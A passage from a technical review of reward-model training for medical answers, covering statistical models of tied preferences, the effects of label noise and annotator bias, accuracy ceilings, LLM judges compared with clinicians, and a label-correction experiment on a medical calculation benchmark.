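The first formula is the same as σ(d − ln θ), so A must be ahead by ln θ to win half the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains that Rao and Kupper saw ln θ as a threshold of perception, where a judge who perceives a smaller difference declares a tie. The threshold τ in the earlier model of tie rates works the same way, though that model assumed a slightly different distribution for the noise.

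When the scores are equal, the tie probability simplifies to (θ − 1) / (θ + 1). That is 33% for θ = 2, 50% for θ = 3 and 67% for θ = 5. As the gap grows, ties become rarer. For θ = 3:

| Score gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | Under 1% |

A developer can set θ in advance. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses 3, on the assumption that equally good answers tie half the time, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, uses 5. Most datasets also contain pairs with a score gap, which tie less often, so 3 is too low for such a dataset if half of all its pairs are ties. For example, if half the pairs had a gap of 0 and the other half a gap of 2, θ = 3 would predict a tie rate of 37%, and θ would have to be about 4.6 to give 50%.

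Learning θ from the data along with the reward model is safer. A developer with enough votes could even fit a separate θ for each clinician. In most disagreements between the doctors in Hosseini and colleagues' study, one saw a winner and the other saw a tie. Fitting θ separately would model part of that disagreement as a difference in thresholds rather than in medical opinion.

#### Why the half-win method also contains a tie model

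Roger Davidson proposed another formula with three outcomes in 1970. With its tie parameter set so that equal answers tie half the time, the formula becomes:

P(A wins) = σ(d/2)²

P(tie) = 2 σ(d/2) σ(−d/2)

This is like tossing a weighted coin twice and calling a tie if the tosses disagree. The negative log-likelihood of a win is −2 ln σ(d/2). For a tie, it is twice the half-win loss at a gap of d/2, minus a constant that doesn't affect training. The half-win method is therefore Davidson's model with the scores on a different scale, and it assumes that two equally good answers tie 50% of the time.

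### How forced and discarded ties distort the gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what happens when annotators would sometimes call a tie but have to pick a winner. They assumed that the annotators follow the Rao–Kupper formula and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. A Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited data of this kind learns the wrong gap:

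learned gap = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small. The error can't exceed ln((1 + θ²) / (2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. For example, if θ = 3 and the true gap is 2, answer A wins 71% of the votes outright and half of the 25% that would have been ties, for a total of 83%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts 83% into a gap of 1.61.

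Liu and colleagues describe this as the bias from disregarding ties, but their proof covers only forced choices. Discarding the ties has the opposite effect. Among the votes that remain, A wins 71 for every 4 that B wins, or 94%, and the learned gap is 2.80. For θ = 3, the two distortions look like this:

| True gap | Learned gap, forced winner | Learned gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
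| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 |

Neither method changes which answer gets the higher score. Within each column, each method also scales the score gaps by a roughly constant factor. Forced choices shrink the gaps by about a fifth, and discarding ties widens them by a quarter to a half. The change in scale matters if a developer reads the gap as a probability or adds the score to another reward, such as one for safety. It matters less in GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group of answers.

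#### What Liu and colleagues measured

In a simulation with invented scores, the tie model estimated the gaps more accurately than the Bradley–Terry model did, but the average improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04 points. Liu and colleagues then trained models on HH-RLHF, a general-purpose dataset of more than 160,000 pairs with no tie option, and subtracted the calculated bias during training. With θ = 5, the test accuracy of a very small language model rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. Because the starting accuracy was close to chance, this gain is weak evidence that the correction would help a competent reward model. Two language models also compared a larger model trained with the correction against one trained without it, and the corrected model won 54% to 56% of the decisive comparisons.

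The dataset had no human tie labels, which Liu and colleagues name as their main limitation, so they used the same two language models to identify ties. Llama 3 identified 847 (about 0.5% of the pairs) and Qwen2 identified 3,553 (about 2%). The team then built training sets with increasing shares of ties and compared ordinary training with a version that used the Rao–Kupper formula, which accounts for ties. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and clearly did so when the training set contained only ties.

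That last result is a good argument against forcing a winner when answers are nearly equal, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the ties. The experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model itself on the pairs. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since the start of training. All scores start at zero, so there are no gaps between them and the tie loss is already at its minimum. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the model unchanged, which means that an essentially untrained model beat one trained to prefer winners among near-equal answers.

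### Tests of tie losses outside medicine

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tested the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a tied pair. Ordinary DPO, which treated the slightly better translation in each tied pair as the winner, did worse with the tied pairs than without them. With the tied pairs included, both tie formulas matched the quality of training on clear pairs alone and changed the original model less.

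The researchers set the Davidson version in these tests to a 50% tie rate for equal answers, which makes it equivalent to the half-win method. The harm therefore probably came from forcing a winner between near-identical translations. If so, a developer can avoid it by using half-win labels, without a special tie formula.

The researchers also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear pairs on new sentences. Under the Rao–Kupper formula and the best of the tested settings, the results were:

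| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Spread of the gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs, ordinary DPO | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao–Kupper | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

A model trained without ties gave very different scores to translations of nearly equal quality. Training on ties fixed this, but the model then recognised fewer of the pairs in which one translation was clearly better. In medicine, this could be a bad trade-off if the missed pairs include dosing errors.

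In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a benefit of training on ties that barely showed in the reward model's accuracy. Their annotators marked individual generated videos as pass or fail. A pass paired with a fail counted as a win, and two passes counted as a tie, which was trained with the half-win loss. The tie-aware reward model was only slightly more accurate than a standard one (78.3% against 77.6%), but when the team used it to train a video generator, a score for how realistic people looked rose to 0.900, compared with 0.869.

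The same explanation applies to text. Bradley–Terry training on decisive pairs puts no limit on the gap between the scores of two good answers. A reward model can therefore give a very high score to a good answer that also has some irrelevant feature, such as bold text, and later training against that reward model then reinforces the feature. Including ties between good answers keeps their scores close. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general test of reward models, includes a set of questions that test for this. A model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the correct answers' scores closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers.

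Lian and colleagues also tried a loss of the Rao–Kupper type, which reached only 77.8% accuracy and a realism score of 0.870. That run also included 150,000 extra ties between two failed videos. Since the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas performed about equally well in the translation tests, the extra ties are a more likely cause of the weaker result than the formula. Two failed videos can differ greatly in quality, but these pairs were labelled as equal.

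Other results give less support for including ties. *RENEW* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens in puzzle games, compared leaving ties out with labelling them 50–50 and found small differences, with neither method consistently better. Ignoring draws improved the predictions from Tang and colleagues' chatbot ratings by a relative 1% to 3%, but those ratings are for whole models, not single answers.

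#### Choosing the ties that teach the most

Ties can correct a preference for length. If clinicians judge a short answer and a long one equally correct, the tie tells the reward model that the extra length earned nothing. The half-win loss pulls the gap towards zero with this strength:

pull = ½ tanh(d/2)

The pull is 0 when the gap between the two scores is 0, 0.23 when the gap is 1 and 0.38 when it is 2, and it levels off at 0.5 as the gap grows. A tie between answers that the reward model already scores equally therefore doesn't change the model.

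In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on decisive pairs, then selected the ties for which its scores for the two answers differed most. Training on these ties reduced the model's reliance on superficial features about as much as training on randomly selected ties, but required fewer of them. The method assumes that the two answers in a tie really are equal in substance. Moya and colleagues ensured this by changing the superficial features of an existing answer to make each tie.

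Clinicians' ties have no such guarantee. A large gap may mean that the reward model is biased, or that its scores reflect an error the clinician overlooked. A second clinician should therefore read the ties with the largest gaps before the developer trains on them. Developers can also construct ties the same way. For example, a language model could pad a good answer about mammograms with harmless background, and a clinician could confirm in a minute that the advice hasn't changed.

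### Quark's tie loss as printed and as described

Quark's developers faced the problem in medicine itself. Xu and colleagues add a second term to the loss for ties, with a weight λ (lambda) that sets how much the ties count:

total loss = loss on decisive pairs + λ × loss on ties

They print the loss for a tied pair as −ln σ(|d|), where |d| is the size of the gap regardless of its direction. This formula does the opposite of what a tie loss should do:

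| Loss for a tied pair | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark, as printed | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Quark, with a minus sign before the size of the gap | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| Half a win each | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.40 |

The printed loss is highest when the two answers have equal scores, so minimising it pushes the scores of tied answers apart. It is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the currently higher-scoring answer treated as the winner. If the reward model slightly favours the longer of two equally correct answers, training on the printed loss strengthens that preference.

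The written description contradicts the printed formula. Xu and colleagues say that the term explicitly models equivalence by minimising the difference between the two scores, so that the gap approaches zero. The simplest explanation is a misprint, since adding one minus sign would turn the printed formula into −ln σ(−|d|), which does pull the gap to zero. But the formula appears under correctness and the description under helpfulness, so the team may instead have used two different losses with nearly the same name.

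A developer who wants the behaviour in the description should use the half-win loss:

loss = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

The half-win pull fades smoothly as the gap between the two scores closes. The version with the extra minus sign still pulls with a strength of 0.5 when the gap is almost zero, which makes the scores jump back and forth past each other.

We can't tell from the 1% to 2% gain in accuracy from tie training which formula the team's program used. Even the printed formula might raise accuracy a little, because it makes the model more confident in guesses that are mostly right. Measuring the score gaps on tied pairs held out of training would be a direct check. If the gaps shrink as training proceeds, the loss works as described.

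### Quark's experiments with more and fewer ties

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of ties. These experiments appear in their work on helpfulness, so they don't directly test ties on correctness. The team started with 3,500 decisive pairs from conversations with several turns and added different numbers of ties:

| Ties added | Decisive pairs per tie | Multi-turn conversations | R1 tests | Average over all tests |
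|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.65% | 62.76% | 71.15% |
| 500 | 7 | 79.64% | 64.55% | 71.85% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 74.56% | 62.15% | 70.52% |
| 2,300 | 1.5 | 75.12% | 61.82% | 71.52% |

R1 is one of the team's groups of internal tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of ties sharpens the model's judgement and that too many dilute what it learns from decisive pairs. The first claim rests on one good run. The second fits the drop at 1,000 ties but not the results at 2,300, where both the multi-turn score and the overall average rose again.

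The overall average in runs with ties never differed by more than 0.7 points from the run without ties. Runs without ties differed from each other by more than that. Their averages were 71.16%, 70.03% and 71.54% with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 decisive pairs, so the average fell when the data doubled from 500 to 1,000 pairs. Random variation between runs seems the most likely reason. The 3-point gain on multi-turn conversations is larger, but on a test of 1,000 pairs, a single score near 77% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

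The recommended proportions don't match the results either. Xu and colleagues recommend a ratio of 3:1 to 4:1 between what they call pairwise and pointwise signals, which from the context seem to mean decisive pairs and ties. If so, the recommended range includes the ratio used in the worst of the three runs with ties, 3.5:1. The best run used 7:1.

A second experiment concerned questions about precautions, such as what to avoid while taking a drug:

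| Training data | Average over all tests | R1 tests | SGS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,456 pairs | 70.62% | 60.70% | 68.40% |
| 1,456 balanced pairs | 71.91% | 64.16% | 68.36% |
| Balanced pairs and 500 ties | 70.98% | 61.63% | 69.00% |
| Balanced pairs and 826 ties | 70.18% | 62.03% | 69.05% |

SGS is another internal group of tests. Xu and colleagues cite its score of 69.05%, the highest in the experiment, as evidence that the benefit of ties extends to other medical tasks. But the same 826 ties lowered the R1 score by 2.1 points and the overall average by 1.7. Balancing the pairs, presumably by length, raised the overall average more than adding ties did in either experiment.

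Ties may still be useful despite these results, and a developer who has already paid clinicians to judge them loses little by testing whether they help. The developer should train each version of the reward model several times from different random starting points, because a 1-point gain in a single run could be due to chance. They should also report results separately for decisive pairs and close calls, because an average can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

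### Why two good answers and two dangerous ones look the same

Every loss so far depends only on the gap between two scores, so it can't distinguish a tie between two right answers from a tie between two wrong ones. In the earlier example, both answers recommend aspirin for a child with chickenpox. Whether the reward model gives both a score of 3 or both a score of −3, the gap is zero and a tie loss changes nothing. The tie label contains no information about whether the scores should be high or low, so collecting more ties doesn't help.

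Decisive pairs only partly fix this. If clinicians also compare one of the aspirin answers with a safe one, the model learns to rank the safe answer higher. But when every answer to a question is dangerous, comparing them with each other can't reveal the danger. GRPO will then reward the least bad answer, and developers will have no meaningful cutoff score for deciding which answers are fit to show patients.

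If clinicians have also marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, the developer can repair this by adding a loss for that mark:

- If the answer is acceptable, loss = −ln σ(s).
- If the answer is unacceptable, loss = −ln σ(−s).

Here s is the score of a single answer, and a score of zero now means a predicted 50% chance that a clinician would accept the answer. Suppose both aspirin answers score 1. The tie loss does not change these scores. The second loss is 1.31 for each answer and pushes both scores down. If two good answers about ibuprofen had the same scores, the second loss would be 0.31 for each and would push both scores up slightly.

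Developers can also use absolute marks to create new pairs. Lian and colleagues paired passing and failing videos made from different prompts, and their reward models did about as well as with pairs from the same prompt. In medicine, a developer could pair a good answer about ibuprofen with a dangerous answer about aspirin and mark the good one as preferred, which would teach the model to make its scores comparable across questions. But if most of the answers about chickenpox were bad, the model could also learn to give low scores to any answer about chickenpox, so the developer needs good and bad answers on every topic.

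Lian and colleagues kept ties between two passes and dropped ties between two fails. They recommend asking whether two items marked "pass" could still differ more than negligibly in quality. If they could, the shared mark isn't a tie. Two acceptable answers about mammograms can easily differ in correctness, so a medical developer should take ties from direct comparisons and not infer them from matching marks. If a clinician compares two dangerous answers and finds them equally harmful, that is a real tie, and the developer can keep it as long as the absolute mark is recorded with it.

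#### Keeping the ranking and the absolute mark apart

The evidence on combining the two kinds of label is mixed. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, and then trained it on preference pairs. The model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for the same preference training without the first stage. This supports using both kinds of label, but RewardBench measures only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the model's scores still had an absolute meaning after preference training.

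Lian and colleagues added a pass-or-fail loss to the reward model's preference loss. Accuracy was almost unchanged, but the average gap between the scores of good and bad videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. The video generator trained with that reward model had a realism score of 0.883, compared with 0.900 without the extra loss. They suspect that the extra loss pushed the reward model's scores towards two clusters, which blurred the finer differences within each.

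Absolute marks can't replace the comparison, either. Wang and colleagues' annotators still preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of the cases where they had rated both as equally helpful. A reward model can avoid this conflict by having two outputs. One learns from the pairs to rank answers, and the other learns from the absolute marks to estimate whether a clinician would accept an answer. During training, the developer can then withhold the reward from any answer that is probably unacceptable, even if it ranks highly.

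### When all the answers in a training group score the same

Ties come back when the developer uses the finished reward model to train the answering model. GRPO turns the rewards for a group of answers into advantages, which decide how much more or less likely each answer becomes:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight answers get exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. That is fine if the answers are equal, but it can also happen because the scoring missed a difference.

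*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that uses rubrics instead of a trained reward model. An AI judge gives each answer +1 for a criterion it gets right, 0 for one it leaves out and −1 for one it gets wrong. The reward is the average of these scores, with a penalty for excessive length. An answer with two criteria right and one wrong gets the same average as an answer with one right and two missing, although only the first contains an error.

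When all eight rewards are identical, the system splits the answers into four pairs and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise, both stay at zero. Only 90 of 847 tied groups received any signal this way. Most of the ties were probably real, since 85% of the tied groups in the last round of training had a perfect score.

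Zhu and colleagues report that this step raised the average score on medical benchmarks only from 51.51 to 51.76, but raised the average on general benchmarks from 62.96 to 74.27. The second gain is hard to attribute to the ties, because it came mostly from a 30-point jump on an instruction-following test and the 90 groups made up only about 0.6% of the training groups. They trained each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the jump. The judge was a language model, and the researchers have not yet compared its choices with clinicians'.

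A conventional reward model creates the opposite problem, because its scores are decimals and almost never match exactly. Suppose tie training works and eight equally good answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and so on up to 2.07. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these answers get the same advantages as if they had scored 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. The model is then trained on differences that clinicians would call a tie, which defeats the purpose of tie training. According to Zhu and colleagues, another medical project, InfiMed-ORBIT, leaves out groups whose rewards differ too little. A developer who has trained on clinicians' ties can set that limit from the data, for example at the typical spread of scores among answers that clinicians judged equal.

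## Testing whether the reward model can be trusted

A reward model trained on clinicians' labels also learns from their errors. How much this harms the model depends mainly on whether the errors are random. Random errors shrink the gaps between scores but still give the better answer the higher score, whereas an error that most clinicians make in the same direction can reverse the order. The test labels also contain both kinds of error, so measured accuracy can understate or overstate how good the model is.

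### What random errors do to scores

Suppose A is clearly more correct than B, so every careful clinician would choose A, but random slips flip 18% of the labels. Across many such pairs, the better answer is preferred in 82% of the labels. As with a soft label, the model's predicted probability settles at that value during training, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.5. With clean labels the gap would keep widening, but A scores higher in both cases.

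The same slips also affect pairs with a less certain winner:

share of labels for A = 0.18 + 0.64 × true chance that A wins

| True gap | True chance that A wins | Share of labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 98% | 81% | 1.44 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% | 1.52 |

Training on these labels shrinks large reward gaps the most. If an answer with a missing detail should score 2 below the better answer, and one with a dangerous dose should score 4 below, the trained model puts the dangerous answer only about a third further behind than the incomplete one. The ranking is still right, but a developer who adds the score to other rewards will penalise the dangerous dose too lightly.

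*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for DPO. If the flips are unrelated to the answers' features, and those features are normally distributed, flips distort the scale of the scores and the probabilities calculated from them but don't bias the direction of the learned preference, which determines every ranking.

Random errors also make each label less informative. When two answers are nearly equal, flipping 18% of the labels shrinks the better answer's lead to 64% of its true size, so a developer needs about 2.4 times as many labels (1 / 0.64²) to measure it equally well. In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that learning followed the same trend even when 33.6% of the labels differed from their noise-free versions, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts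 that noisy labels increase the number of comparisons needed for the trend to appear.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested real reward models on general-purpose data by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half, 72% with three-quarters and 53% with all of them. Roughly half of the random labels would have favoured the right answer by chance, so fewer labels were wrong than these fractions suggest. Accuracy also varied widely by type of question. With three-quarters of the labels random, it was still 74% on safety questions but only 55% on difficult chat questions, where the answers are harder to tell apart.

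Clinicians mislabel some pairs more often than others. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) considers it more realistic to flip the labels of close pairs more often than those of clear ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a simple version, in which doubling the noise halves every score gap. A pair that annotators used to label correctly 90% of the time then gets the right label only 75% of the time. Because every gap shrinks by the same factor, an answer with a dangerous dose that was twice as far behind as one with a missing detail stays twice as far behind. In medicine, mistakes on pairs that should be clear are more worrying, as when a hurried clinician misses a tenfold dosing error.

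### Why more data doesn't cure a bias

Suppose A's greater correctness gives it a lead of 1, but B is longer, and clinicians' preference for long answers is worth 1.5 to B. B then wins 62% of the labels. The margin of error on that estimate is about 10 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1 point with 10,000, so the extra data makes the reward model's estimate more precise but still leads it to rank the worse answer higher. Majority votes increase the error, as they do when clinicians share an outdated guideline. With three clinicians per pair, B wins 68% of the labels.

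A bias of this size reverses the ranking only when correctness gives the better answer a small lead. If correctness gave A a lead of 3, A would still win, but by 1.5. A developer could therefore see good results on obvious errors while the model ranks answers with subtler errors by length.

Confidence is another candidate besides length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an annotator may reward it even when the answer is wrong. In the mammogram example, an annotator could prefer a confident schedule for the wrong country to an answer that starts with a question about where the woman lives.

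Ordinary test pairs won't reveal such a bias if the same clinicians labelled them. A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers will agree with test labels that also favour long answers, which will raise its measured accuracy.

### Why measured accuracy has a limit

If mistakes alone explain the split votes in Lyu and colleagues' data, each physician is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 91%. A reward model that always picked the more correct answer would match one physician's labels on about 82% of pairs and majority labels on about 91%. The other 9% would count as model errors even though the majority labels were wrong.

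For a less accurate model, the measured figure combines two cases. The model matches the label when both are right and, with only two options, when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × label accuracy + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − label accuracy)

| True accuracy of the reward model | Measured against one physician | Measured against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 91% |
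| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The formula assumes that the model and the physicians make independent mistakes. If the model has learned the physicians' mistakes, it can score above 91%, so such a score should worry a developer. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset paper on detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate and warns that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' errors.

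A reward model trained on labels that are 82% right can have a true accuracy above 82%, because random errors in the labels partly cancel out over many training pairs.

#### A ceiling set too low

Developers sometimes treat the rate at which two experts agree as the highest accuracy a model could reach. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, which covers long research reports on subjects such as law, business and science. At least three of their 16 experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The team trained a model to write a scoring rubric for each question, and a second model used the rubrics to score the reports. The experts' preferred report scored higher in 65.7% of held-out pairs.

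Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs, not from limits of the model. But they tested against majority labels, and a majority is usually more reliable than one expert. If mistakes explain all the disagreement, each expert is right about 83% of the time and the majority is right 92% of the time, so a perfect model would score 92%. The limit is 71.4% only if about 43% of the pairs are perfectly clear and the experts are evenly divided on all the others, so that the majority labels on the divided pairs are random and no model can predict them better than chance.

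The real limit is probably between 71% and 92%, and the agreement rate alone can't narrow that range. The model has covered nearly three-quarters of the distance from chance (50%) to the lower limit, but little more than a third of the distance to the higher one. The same calculation for Lyu and colleagues' medical pairs gives a range of 70% to 91%.

A model can also agree with a group of people better than they agree with each other. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) explains why this happens with essay marks. Both markers' errors lower the agreement between them, while a model that predicts their average is compared with a less noisy target. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), which used 168 generated images, weighted kappa between pairs of the four annotators averaged 0.53. An AI judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 against each annotator but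 0.73 against the majority. The same judge scored higher against the majority because the majority was a more reliable standard than a single annotator.

#### Correcting for label errors

A developer who knows the label accuracy can reverse the formula to estimate a model's true accuracy. If a model scores 75% against labels that are 91% correct, its estimated true accuracy is about 80%. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel plans, used a version of the formula for three answer options. Its human annotators agreed with each other in 71.7% of cases, and the researchers calculated from this that each annotator was right 83.9% of the time. Their model agreed with people in 60.3% of cases, which they corrected to an estimated accuracy of 68.9%.

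As a check, they calculated how often three annotators should all agree, and the result closely matched the observed 59.0%. This match can't show that the annotators were making mistakes rather than holding different defensible views, because the pairwise agreement rate almost determines the unanimous rate whatever the cause of the disagreement.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that the estimated ceiling depends substantially on how it is calculated. It gives a single figure for how close a model comes to the ceiling only if the claim holds under the most conservative estimate, and otherwise reports a range. Developers of medical reward models should do the same, calculating the ceiling once with disagreement treated as error and once with it treated as ambiguity.

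### Where Quark's reward model succeeds and fails

Xu and colleagues report the Quark reward model's accuracy by score. It was right nearly 90% of the time when the score was above 0.8 or below 0.2, and noticeably less often when the score was between 0.4 and 0.6. They conclude that the model easily separates good answers from poor ones, but that its scores for mediocre answers are uncertain.

A good model should produce some of this pattern. If the score is a predicted probability that one answer beats another, a prediction of 0.9 should be right 90% of the time and a prediction of 0.5 only half the time. A model that was right 90% of the time at 0.5 would be badly calibrated. It matters more how many real comparisons have predictions near 0.5. GRPO compares answers that the same model wrote to the same question, so close calls may be much more common during training than in a test set with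 answers from different models.

The results by type of question are more troubling. The model scored 0.74 on causes of disease, 0.71 on how well treatments work, 0.62 on treatment plans and 0.57 on precautions. Xu and colleagues call these figures correctness scores, although they appear in the team's work on helpfulness. If they are pairwise accuracies, the model does only slightly better than chance on precautions, such as which drugs a patient shouldn't combine.

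Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the clinical judgement such questions require. Noisier labels could also contribute, since the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated the relevant risks. A developer needs to know how often clinicians agree on each type of question to distinguish a weak model from noisy labels.

The Quark system also scores answers against rubrics, and for that scorer Xu and colleagues report how many pairs it ranked correctly for each one it ranked incorrectly. Converted to percentages, the ratios are:

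| Problem in the worse answer | Right rankings per wrong one | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously misunderstands the question | 4.74 | 83% |
| Leaves out a core part of the answer | 3.30 | 77% |
| Medical risk | 1.25 | 56% |
| Contradiction in the main argument | 1.00 | 50% |
| Internal contradiction | 0.50 | 33% |

The scorer is good at detecting off-topic or incomplete answers, which a careful layperson could often do too. On medical risk, it is close to guessing. The 33% doesn't show how many pairs it is based on, so it could be bad luck, but a developer who saw only the average would miss the weakness.

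### Off-the-shelf judges against clinicians

Instead of training a reward model, a developer might use an existing language model to choose between answers. Nagar and colleagues tested five language models on hospital cases, using only pairs of answers on which two clinicians had made the same choice. The models could choose either answer or a tie.

| Judge | Agreement with two orthopaedic surgeons | Agreement with two family doctors |
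|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 69% |

Nagar and colleagues note that no judge was best with both the surgeons and the family doctors. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the surgeons on 98.7% of the pairs with an agreed winner, and the family doctors on 77.9%. That rule beats every judge with the surgeons, while with the family doctors it beats GPT-5 and roughly equals GPT-4.1-mini. The surgeons' choices therefore can't show whether a judge recognises correct medicine. Their agreed winner was also nearly always the same model, which helps explain why no judge's kappa exceeded 0.05 with the surgeons, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 with the family doctors.

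The family doctors' judgements provide a better test, but an easy one, because it kept the 136 pairs on which the doctors agreed about the winner and dropped the 156 on which they disagreed. Much of the model judges' success also came from comparisons with the weakest model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Qwen3-32B matched the doctors 97% of the time in those comparisons, but 72% of the time when the alternative was GPT-5.

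Nagar and colleagues also report that GPT-5 preferred its own answer in every orthopaedic comparison with their model, and interpret this as self-preference. But Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 preferred GPT-5's answer about 91% of the time, a difference of roughly two pairs out of about two dozen. It seems more likely that most of the LLM judges favoured GPT-5's shorter answers and the surgeons didn't.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a design that could separate these explanations. Eight models from four companies or families answer 620 medical questions, and all eight then judge the answers. Researchers can compare a model's judgement of its own answer with the other seven models' judgements of it. For 200 of the questions, the judges also see which model wrote each answer.

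#### Judging answers about medical images

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 1,026 questions about medical images. They kept questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, collected answers from 12 models and randomly picked two answers per question. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and creativity.

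Of the 32 models tested as judges, OpenAI's o1 did best, agreeing with the practitioners 68.9% of the time. Qwen2-VL-72B reached 65.3%, and most models built for medicine reached only about 54% to 55%. Medical training evidently didn't make those models good judges. But all the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models judge.

It is also hard to know what a perfect judge would have scored. The practitioners had to choose a winner, even though two randomly picked answers will often be equally right or equally wrong. Ding and colleagues support their labels by reporting that at least two of the three practitioners agreed in every case they checked, but as with the UltraMedical experts, at least two of three people must agree when there are only two options. The criteria also include creativity, so a judge could lose marks without making any medical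 mistake.

Ding and colleagues tried to improve a small judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, with 10,000 further questions. Training it on a larger model's answers raised agreement from 52.2% to 57.5%. Training it with DPO to prefer the larger model's answers over a very small model's raised agreement only to 54.9%, a gain within the margin of error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, offers a possible reason. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model may learn only coarse distinctions from the data, not subtle ones about truth.

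### An experiment that changed only the labels

Random label errors might cancel out over thousands of examples, so better labels may not be worth their cost. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tested this by training the same model twice on the same questions, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones.

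The questions came from MedCalc-Bench, a dataset of about 11,000 patient notes. Each question asks for a score that doctors calculate routinely, such as stroke risk. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and 55 hand-written programs, one per type of score, used them to calculate the label. An answer counts as right if it is within 5% of the label.

Ye and colleagues found several kinds of error in the labels. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. A program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one item twice. Some questions had no sensible answer, including one that asked how much fluid to give a patient who was actually a 1.1 kg cat. Others had more than one defensible answer, because the note covered several weeks without saying which day to score, or because guidelines for converting opioid doses had changed.

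To correct the labels, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve each question from scratch five times, with web search and code execution, and kept an answer if at least four attempts agreed. The model could also answer "can't be calculated". This produced new labels for 4,593 training questions and 887 test questions. The new label contradicted the original on 32% of those test questions.

Three physicians then worked out 50 of the disputed test answers without seeing either label. Their results matched the new label 37 times and the original 10 times. The team had chosen cases with the largest discrepancies, so these rates don't describe the dataset as a whole.

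For the main experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and its reward was based 90% on a correct result and 10% on a readable format. The two runs used the same settings and the same 4,593 questions in the same order, and differed only in the labels used to judge which results were correct.

| Labels used for the reward | Accuracy on 887 test questions |
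|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% |
| Corrected | 71.4% |

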